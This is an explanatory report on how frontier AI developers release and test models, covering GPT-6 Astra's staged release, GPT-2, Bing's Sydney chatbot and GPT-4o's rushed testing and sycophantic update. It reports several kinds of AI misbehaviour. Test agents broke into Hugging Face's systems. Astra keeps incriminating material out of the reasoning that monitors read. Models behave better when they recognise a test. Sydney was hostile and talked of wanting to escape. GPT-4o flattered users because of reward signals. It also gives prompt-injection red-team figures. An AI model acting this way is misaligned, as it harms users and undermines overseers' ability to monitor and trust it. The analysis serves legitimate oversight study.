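# Release speed and testing by deployment at frontier AI developers

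## What releasing a frontier model involves

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its developer, the company that trains it, decides when other people may use it. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release models they know are imperfect. They test each model before release and publish some of the results, and they rely partly on public use to find problems the tests missed. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes this as a principle called iterative deployment, in which each model in public use provides lessons for making the next one safer.

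A model reaches the public in stages, and the developer can undo less at each stage. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a useful example because the company wrote about it at nearly every stage.

### From training to general release

Training adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how it responds. Nobody outside the company has the model during training, so the developer can stop a run and lose only time and computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and held back its largest planned run for longer.

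The developer then runs pre-deployment evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level on its own scale of hacking ability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the training data had contained some of the answers, so it built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model was at the Critical level, and it had delayed parts of the release to strengthen the safeguards.

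Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks on Astra that hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an attacker with 15 tries per scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, against 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the weakness remained, and OpenAI had measured it by the day of release.

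Developers usually put a model to work in-house before they sell it, a stage called internal deployment. Things can still go wrong at this stage, and although a developer can halt its own agents in minutes, it cannot undo a break-in at another company. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits, before staff could use it. The company also restricted its use at first and ran monitors that could page a human to stop a task. OpenAI had reason to be careful because earlier that summer, agents it was running through a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

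A limited release gives selected users or organisations access to the model. Astra went first to members of an OpenAI access programme, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Some models stay in limited release for longer. In July Google offered a model for finding and patching security flaws only to governments and chosen partners, according to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026). The developer knows who these users are and can revoke their access, but they keep anything they have already made with the model.

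After general release, anyone who signs up or pays can use the model. It normally still runs on the developer's servers, which receive users' requests and send back answers. The developer can therefore add a filter, close an account or carry out a rollback, which means withdrawing the model or update and restoring the earlier one. A rollback affects only later conversations, not code the model wrote that is already running or advice that users have already followed.

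Developers keep working on a model after its release, and later updates can introduce new faults. They also build new products that use an existing model in new ways. On 29 September, less than four weeks after publishing Astra's original safety results, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card for "dots", always-on agents that run on the model.

All these remedies depend on the developer keeping the weights to itself. Some developers publish them instead, so anyone can download, copy and run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot delete those copies, force a correction onto them, or see what people do with them. Taking down its own download page does not reverse the release, because people can make more copies from any that survive. People can also train the model further, which can remove its refusals. For this reason, OpenAI advises any developer thinking of sharing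 weights to consider how a malicious party might modify them.

### Who signs off, and what outsiders can read

Outsiders learn about these stages mainly from two kinds of document, both written by the developer. A system card, which some developers call a model card, describes one model's tests, risks and safeguards. Astra's card includes some unflattering results. For example, it reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating material out of its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. On 22 September, 19 days after the model's release, OpenAI corrected a set of health scores in the card because it had misconfigured the original tests.

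A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which test results call for which safeguards, or for a halt. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Such frameworks began as voluntary, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that they have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

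At OpenAI and Anthropic, the executives responsible for the business also make the final decision on whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to deploy. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, normally hear of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway.

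Developers can also rewrite their own rules. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only for as long as it believes it holds a significant lead. The argument has some merit, but this promise is much weaker than an unconditional one and applies least when competition is most intense.

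Anthropic issued nine versions of this policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. It logs the changes publicly and describes several as minor. Anyone checking whether a release kept the company's promises must still first work out which promises applied on the day of the release.

### The pace in 2026

On 18 November 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, gave Neon a score of 61 on an index, one point above Google's previous model (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Neon was also cheaper and faster to run. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 17 November, about eleven weeks after the first Astra.

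Releases were just as frequent in early September. Anthropic updated two models on a Tuesday, Meta and Google each released one the next day, and GPT-6 Astra followed on Thursday. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that everyone was speeding up and attributed this partly to people returning from their summer holidays.

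The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 counted eight flagship models released by Anthropic and six by OpenAI between the start of 2026 and 22 September, an average of one every 19 days between them (*平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了*, 2026). A chart that the outlet cites gives an interval of 73 days for 2023. "Flagship" is a loose term, though, and counts like this mix new models with modest upgrades. Some models also take longer to ship. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, pointed out that Google had repeatedly delayed its larger Pro model while releasing the small ones quickly.

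The pace of releases matters because learning from each one takes time. Anthropic publishes its fullest safety assessments, called Risk Reports, every three to six months rather than with each model. At its 2026 release rate, that is one report for roughly three to five flagship models, although a significantly more capable model calls for a separate analysis. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) cites figures from the web-hosting company Vercel that put the half-life of a model in use at six weeks. The figures cover one vendor's customers, mostly software teams, and the general public may well switch more slowly. But if the half-life is even roughly right, a fault that takes two months to become visible will often be found after many users have left the model.

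### A fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations

Some faults are too rare for testing to catch reliably. If a fault appears at random in one conversation out of 100,000, and a developer runs 20,000 test conversations, the chance that none of them shows the fault is 0.99999^20,000, or about 82%. The developer will therefore probably see a clean result and release the model. Testing on this scale is realistic, since OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before releasing Astra.

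Now suppose, for illustration, that the public has 100 million conversations a day with the model. The fault would appear about 1,000 times on the first day, and on average it would first appear within a minute and a half.

The case for learning from release is that public use produces in minutes failures the laboratory would probably have missed, and the developer can use them in later tests. OpenAI tests new models on difficult conversations taken from real use, and on answers that users of earlier models had flagged as wrong. But someone has to notice the failures. If a fault affects 1,000 users in a day and one in a hundred complains, the developer gets ten complaints, mixed in with others. Each of the 1,000 cases also happened to a person. Finding a fault this way does little harm when it is a wrong date in a history answer, but it is a terrible way to discover that a model encourages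 people who are thinking of suicide, even if the number of cases is the same.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the rate were 3/n, the chance of n clean results in a row would be (1 − 3/n)^n, which is roughly e^(−3), or 5%, and a higher rate would make that chance smaller. For 20,000 clean tests, the upper limit is 15 failures in 100,000, so at 100 million conversations a day the result is compatible with as many as 15,000 failures daily. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million clean tests, equal to three days of public traffic.

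That guarantee holds only if the tests are independent of each other and resemble real use. Suppose the fault appears only in very long conversations, which make up 1% of use, and occurs in one in 1,000 of them. The overall rate is still one in 100,000. A developer that tests only short conversations will never see the fault. As it runs more tests, the upper bound it calculates with the rule of three will keep falling, but that bound won't apply to real use. If the developer suspects long conversations, testing about 3,000 of them gives it a 95% chance of finding the fault. Targeted tests can therefore find faults that a much larger number of untargeted tests would miss, but only if someone has guessed which conditions to test.

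A lack of independence between tests is harder to notice. Twenty thousand tests that are slight variations on 200 scenarios may carry little more information than 200 tests, for which the ceiling is 1.5%. The rule also fails for malicious users, who look for failures and try again when they don't find one. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

OpenAI concedes much of this. In one evaluation it planted tempting targets around a very hard hacking exercise, and Astra attacked none of them. Six days after release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The mismatch between tests and ordinary use can also make a model look worse than it is, because many of OpenAI's safety tests consist of cases that earlier models handled badly. Error rates on those tests are a poor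 guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use.

No developer can test a model enough to be certain it has no faults, so some will always reach the public. For the cases from 2019 to 2026, the question is which faults were unavoidable. Answering it means judging whether what the developer learned from a release was worth the harm, and whether it could have learned the same thing with less harm from another month of testing or a smaller first group of users. That judgment depends on who bears the harm, since the users who run into a fault are rarely the people who chose the release date. It also depends on what the developer already knew that day, and on whether anyone outside the company can find out what it knew.

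## GPT-2, Bing chat and GPT-4: how staged release became a policy

### GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI was already releasing a model, GPT-2, in steps and studying the effects of each step. GPT-2 was a text generator trained to predict the next word across 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more, but it also repeated itself, changed the subject without reason and sometimes described fires burning under water.

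On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2 but kept back the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warns that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam. OpenAI released a version less than a tenth as large, and withheld the training data and training code too. The company called this an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other groups could build a copy, so withholding the model could only limit who did so first and give researchers some time to discuss what they should publish.

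In May 2019 OpenAI began calling its approach staged release, which it defined as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". It published larger and larger versions of GPT-2, each of them to everyone, whereas the term now usually means letting more and more people use one model. Because OpenAI published the weights each time, it could not reverse a release and controlled only the timing of the next one.

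| Month in 2019 | Parameters released | Where things stood |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and promises to discuss its strategy again in six months |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI starts sharing the larger versions with selected partners and publishes samples of text from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | Four research organisations are studying the model; OpenAI has spoken with more than five groups that replicated GPT-2 |
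| November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI reports no strong evidence of misuse; other developers have released larger models |

(OpenAI's earliest posts give slightly lower figures for the three smaller versions.)

Between release steps, OpenAI relied on its partners' research and its own monitoring for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how the company watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. The team sorted possible attackers into three tiers: people with little skill, people able to program a spam tool, and well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones. It found forum users discussing misuse of GPT-2, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. The discussion had died down by mid-May, and Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage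 of the release had prompted it.

This monitoring could reveal very little about the most capable actors. Government-backed groups don't plan their operations on public forums, and OpenAI said it couldn't devote significant resources to tracking them. The company's finding of minimal misuse therefore applies mostly to amateurs.

The partners' work was more informative, and some of it was discouraging. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but it estimated in August that a usable detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

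Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Each version has about twice as many parameters as the one before, but the first doubling added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. OpenAI gave that small second increase as a reason for releasing the full model. This is an unusually clear example of a developer using a weaker model to judge the risk of a stronger one. It worked because the models had the same design and training data and differed only in size.

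Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the process had given OpenAI the confidence to publish. They also reported that weighing harms against benefits before publication was hard and that each partnership needed long legal negotiations. They mostly could not find out how far other groups had got with their own copies of the model, although the value of waiting depended on this. They recommended better frameworks for such decisions, standard ways to share models with outside researchers, and channels for laboratories to tell each other about upcoming releases.

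Many academics thought at the time that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, was more sympathetic. His institute had used a staged release for its own text generator, and he told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but wondered "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The absence of visible misuse doesn't settle the matter, because GPT-2 may never have been dangerous, the delay may have helped, or skilled attackers may have used the model where OpenAI couldn't see them. There is also no way to observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February 2019.

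One weakness of the process was that OpenAI chose who got early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, proposed giving that choice to a neutral "staged release board". Without such a board, outside auditors might fear that a developer would cut off their access if they shared unflattering results.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview", meaning that the product was unfinished and the company wanted to learn from how people used it. Anyone could sign up, so this was a general release from the first day, without the stages OpenAI had used for GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's weights on its own servers, so it could still change or withdraw the model after release, which it could not do with GPT-2 once it had published the weights.

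The company's board learned of the launch only after it had happened. Helen Toner, a board member at the time, said in 2024 that Altman had given the directors no advance notice, as Lazzaro (2024) reported in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*. Even if Altman didn't need the board's permission, the directors couldn't ask what the tests had found without knowing that a release was coming.

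In *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI*, a 2023 profile in The Atlantic, Altman described the launch as a public service and said he had "zero regrets". He saw the alternative as OpenAI continuing to build in private for another five years.

The launch probably also hurried OpenAI's rivals. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, called the competition "a race to the bottom" in which companies release products before anyone fully understands them. If she is right, some of the harm from an early release comes from other companies' products, and the company that released first will not find it by studying its own users.

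### Bing chat and GPT-4

In February 2023 Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. Microsoft (2023) lists GPT-4 among the technologies behind the chatbot, which used an early version of the model that OpenAI had not yet announced. OpenAI released GPT-4 about five weeks later, in March.

Microsoft initially limited access to Bing chat, but two weeks after the launch more than a million people in 169 countries could use it. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him, and that he was not happily married. It was hostile to some other users.

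Microsoft identified a cause within days. Jordi Ribas, the executive in charge of search, wrote that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model and lead it into "a tone that we did not intend". The company limited conversations to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. It later relaxed the limit, and DT Next's *Microsoft testing Bing Chat on Google Chrome, Safari* reported that conversations in Microsoft's own browser could run to 30 turns.

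Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose he was glad the conversation had taken place in public, because such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". This is the strongest form of the argument for learning from release, but it doesn't fit well with what Microsoft had available before the launch.

On 23 November 2022, more than two months before the launch, a user in India named Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had turned rude. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the messages were authentic but noted that they closely resembled those Roose and others received. The Microsoft representative who answered Gupta apparently did not know what the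 post was about.

Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft before the launch about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers from the early model. Microsoft had already had to withdraw a chatbot, Tay, soon after its debut in 2016, because Twitter users had got it to post racist and sexist messages.

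Even without Gupta's post, Microsoft could have found the fault by testing long conversations. If, for example, one long conversation in 50 turned hostile, then by the rule of three, about 150 long test conversations would have given a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case. A small team could have held that many in a few days. The real rate may have been much lower, and perhaps Microsoft did run such tests and was unlucky. But people were obviously going to have long conversations with a chatbot, so if Microsoft's testers neglected them, the test plan had a gap that the company could have filled without a million users.

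The cap also counts against Scott's view. The five-turn limit was simple enough for Microsoft to impose within weeks of the launch, so the company could have started with it and raised it as evidence came in. Roose and the others would have had a duller chatbot, but Microsoft would still have learned most of what it needed to know about how people used the product.

### The test in India

How much Microsoft and OpenAI knew before the launch remained unclear for more than a year. The two companies ran a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft has said that the companies established the board's procedures in 2021 and used them on several models, including GPT-4.

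In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, gave a different account in a New York Times report also carried by the NZ Herald. He said Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. By his account, Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop the wider launch. His claim about the missing approval is secondhand, so it is weaker evidence than something he saw himself.

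A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests in India had used any OpenAI models and said that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. Microsoft later withdrew that denial. In August 2024 two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), wrote to Altman about Microsoft's admission that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India before the safety approval. They asked OpenAI to list every occasion on which its products had bypassed safety procedures.

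It is still uncertain which model Gupta was talking to. When reporters asked about Sydney in February 2023, Microsoft told Semafor and others that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". Gupta may have used one of those, or the early GPT-4. If it was the early GPT-4, Microsoft had a complaint about nearly the same system it was about to launch. Otherwise, it had evidence that Sydney could turn hostile even on a weaker model, which should have made the company examine the stronger one more closely.

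This history is discouraging for outsiders trying to find out what a developer knew. Microsoft's February 2023 statement didn't mention that GPT-4 had been part of the tests, and its June 2024 denial was wrong. Microsoft corrected the denial 16 months after the launch, and only because a former employee had spoken to a newspaper.

### What six months of testing bought

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. "We spent six months making GPT-4 safer and more aligned," the company said in its announcement (quoted in Fortune, 2023). On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, to respond to requests for forbidden content, and 40% more likely to give factual answers. At first OpenAI offered GPT-4 only to developers and to subscribers paying $20 a month. Critics later compared the six months spent on GPT-4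 with the far less time OpenAI gave some of its subsequent models.

GPT-4 had plenty of faults, but its release produced nothing like the Sydney episode. The extra months of testing may be part of the reason, but the two products also differed in other ways. Microsoft had connected its version to a search engine and written its own instructions for the chatbot's character, and it may have trained the model differently. OpenAI also had five weeks to learn from Bing's public troubles before launching GPT-4, so some of GPT-4's better behaviour may be due to Microsoft's early release. The published figures don't help much in separating these explanations, because they measure responses to forbidden requests and factual errors, not whether a chatbot becomes hostile to its user after an hour.

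So the comparison can't show how much each month of testing helped, only that a developer could improve a model of this kind a great deal before releasing it to the public. Microsoft gave a million people access to an earlier version while that work was still going on.

### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

During the Bing episode in February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that it was critical to show people these tools early, "while still somewhat broken", to get enough input and enough attempts to get things right. OpenAI published a fuller version of this argument for early release in March 2025 and restated it in 2026, when it had much more powerful models. The argument depends on three claims: that laboratory tests miss things, that society needs time to adapt, and that AI progress is continuous, so that each system provides lessons for the next.

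OpenAI argues that nobody can predict every problem from theory or laboratory experiments, so developers must also "test systems in the real world". Bing gives this argument some support, because Microsoft's testers either missed the chatbot's hostility or underestimated it, and a few days of public use made it impossible to ignore. But real-world testing doesn't require a launch to a million people. A user in the smaller test in India had already reported the problem. Nothing suggests that the report reached anyone who could act on it, and if it did, they went ahead anyway. More users would have made the problem more noticeable, but having someone read complaints from the test would probably have worked as well and exposed far fewer people to it.

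*Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, draws the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's. It recommends that Microsoft and OpenAI test more cautiously in the laboratory first, and that companies withdraw products whose risks they can't thoroughly reduce. Taken literally, the second recommendation would rule out nearly every model, since testing can't remove every fault. But the advice to look for faults like Sydney's in the laboratory holds up better than Scott's remark.

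The claim about society is that people, companies and governments learn to live with AI by meeting it in small increments, and that nobody would be ready if developers built in private for years and then released something far more powerful. This seems right, though incomplete, and ChatGPT certainly got people's attention. Oddly, OpenAI had given the same reason for waiting in 2019. Solaiman and colleagues hoped that the nine months before the full release of GPT-2 would give the public "time to adapt" to a world in which text deserved a little less trust.

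To adapt, people need to see a weaker system and then have some time before a stronger one arrives. Early release provides only the first of these. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, and the models were all versions of one system. In 2022 and 2023, ChatGPT, Bing chat and GPT-4 reached the public within three and a half months, and few schools or legislatures can change anything in that time. Bing chat and GPT-4 came out too close together for anyone to tell whether encountering Bing chat had prepared people for GPT-4.

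The argument depends most on AI progress being continuous. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had once imagined that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly anything a person can, would arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, experience with weak systems would be of little use, and a developer could only practise by treating them with more caution than they needed. The company now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

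These cases offer decent evidence for continuity. The Cornell ratings rose smoothly with each size of GPT-2. If Gupta's complaint concerned an older model, then the behaviour that alarmed Roose had appeared in a weaker system first, as OpenAI's view would predict. But Microsoft launched anyway. Continuity means there will often be a warning, but a company still has to look for it and be willing to delay when it finds one.

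Developers also affect how continuous progress is, because they choose the size of each step. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. He doubted that OpenAI's models would always differ so little. OpenAI made a similar concession, writing that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

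Even if all three claims are true, they don't fully support OpenAI's conclusion. They are reasons to release models gradually and watch what happens, but they don't determine how long to test beforehand or how many people should be in the first group. Microsoft could have accepted all three and still started Bing with a five-turn limit on conversations and a few thousand users. The argument also depends on the harm from each release being small enough to accept and possible to correct. OpenAI recognises this limit and expects that some future models may be too risky for ordinary release. It says it might then restrict them to trusted users or controlled settings, or release only things the models have made.

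### Brundage's objection

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, liked most of the 2025 statement but objected to its account of GPT-2, which OpenAI had offered as its example of the old, exaggerated caution. Brundage had helped plan the GPT-2 release and was the second author of the report on it. He replied that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared what it learned at each step. He wrote that none of the caution had depended on thinking that AGI would arrive suddenly.

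Brundage was defending his own work, but the documents from 2019 mostly support his account. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI would use findings from the smaller models "to inform the actions taken with larger ones", which is nearly a definition of iterative deployment. They gave spam, disinformation and impersonation as their reasons for caution, not a sudden leap to AGI.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's version. In 2019 Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that if the field succeeded in building AGI, it would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some. So GPT-2 was partly a rehearsal, as the 2025 statement implies. But people also rehearse for things they expect to come gradually, and Clark's remark doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI exaggerated GPT-2's danger for practice.

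Brundage cared about the history because he thought OpenAI was using it to justify a burden of proof under which "concerns are alarmist" and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger is a reason to stop. Without that evidence, the default would be to "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. Its statement doesn't explicitly set such a standard, and it commits the company to acting before risks fully materialise. But describing the company's most careful release as a product of outdated thinking makes it harder for people to argue for delays in the future.

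Bing's launch shows how the burden of proof can affect a release decision. Before the launch, Microsoft had an unverified complaint on a support forum and, if the Wall Street Journal's report is right, a warning about bizarre answers from its partner, OpenAI. This was not overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, so a company that required such evidence before delaying would have launched on schedule. OpenAI had used a different standard in August 2019, when it said that a finding from a single research partner could change its plan to publish the full GPT-2. By that standard, Microsoft had enough reason to spend a few more weeks testing long conversations.

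## GPT-4o: a week of safety testing and a withdrawn update

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the main model behind ChatGPT. A year earlier, the company had promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously before release. GPT-4o was its first major opportunity to apply its new Preparedness Framework.

### The launch of May 2024

Three people familiar with GPT-4o's launch told the Washington Post that OpenAI's leaders had set the date and that safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests to meet it. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The newspaper also reported, in July 2024, that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

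The tests took a single week, despite complaints from employees. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, told the newspaper he had realised in April that time would be tight and had agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. He said the team rehearsed for weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to study the results. He thought a week had been enough, but he admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and said the team's view afterwards was "Let's not do it again."

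OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She pointed out that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and said it would allow more time in future.

Both sides agree that the testing took a week, and even the unhappy employees had expected GPT-4o to pass. The fallback plan was a sensible precaution, but as described, it could change only which version of GPT-4o OpenAI launched, not the launch date. A week of testing can reveal an obvious danger but leaves little time to investigate an ambiguous result, especially when the people interpreting it have been told to hurry.

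The preparedness tests also covered only catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severely harm or kill many people. OpenAI tested for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. GPT-4o later became notorious for flattering its users and for its conversations with people in despair, and another month of the same tests would probably not have revealed either problem.

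### Days of testing for later models

OpenAI's later models did not get longer testing. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate its models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers had less than a week with the next release, o3, a model designed to reason at length before answering, whereas GPT-4 had been in testing for six months.

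Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes one person who had worked on testing o3: "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." Another person recalled that testers had discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. A test lasting a few days would presumably have missed them.

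OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had automated many of its tests. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The reply is partly persuasive, because a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and there is nothing special about six months. But automation mostly speeds up tests that somebody has already designed. People found GPT-4's capabilities by exploring a model they did not yet understand, and automation doesn't necessarily make that exploration faster.

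The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises two more specific complaints from the Financial Times report. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models for some dangerous tasks, which means training them further on specialised material to see how much they could help a determined attacker. According to the Financial Times, it had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for the newer o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for o3-mini itself. OpenAI answered that no standard required such tests, and that it followed best practice and was open about its methods.

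The other complaint was that OpenAI sometimes tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model that it then continued to develop, so the public received a version the testers had never seen. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may be true of the abilities that the preparedness tests measure, since a little extra training is unlikely to add much knowledge of biology, but behaviour can change more easily. Two weeks after the report appeared, OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that it expected to be fairly subtle, and the model's character changed so much that the company had to withdraw the update.

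Outsiders could not settle any of this themselves. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who had described the Bing test in India, pointed out in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* that no law required AI companies to disclose their models' true abilities.

### How user ratings made GPT-4o sycophantic

A sycophantic model flatters its users and agrees with them when it shouldn't. After the April 2025 update, people reported that ChatGPT praised almost any idea they put to it and supported "outright delusions and destructive ideas", according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI said the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

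OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the mistake in unusual detail. To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe. The relative weights of all the signals determine what sort of model results.

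For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often means something went wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. The update also included other changes, such as to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

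Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users score them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 30% of the total, the candid answer scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71 and the flattering one 0.69, so training still favours candour. If memory then lets the model tailor its flattery to each person, raising the users' score for it to 1.0, the flattering answer's total rises to 0.72 and training favours flattery. Without the user ratings, the candid answer would still lead by 0.8 to 0.6, so neither change causes the problem alone, and a developer that tests them one at a time will not see it.

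### Why the launch went ahead

OpenAI had three main kinds of evidence about the finished update. Its offline evaluations, which are standard sets of test questions, generally looked good. So did its A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of people using the old one. The third kind came from what the company calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to the model. Some of these testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

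None of the offline evaluations OpenAI used for releases measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". The company also had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI put the good metrics ahead of the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

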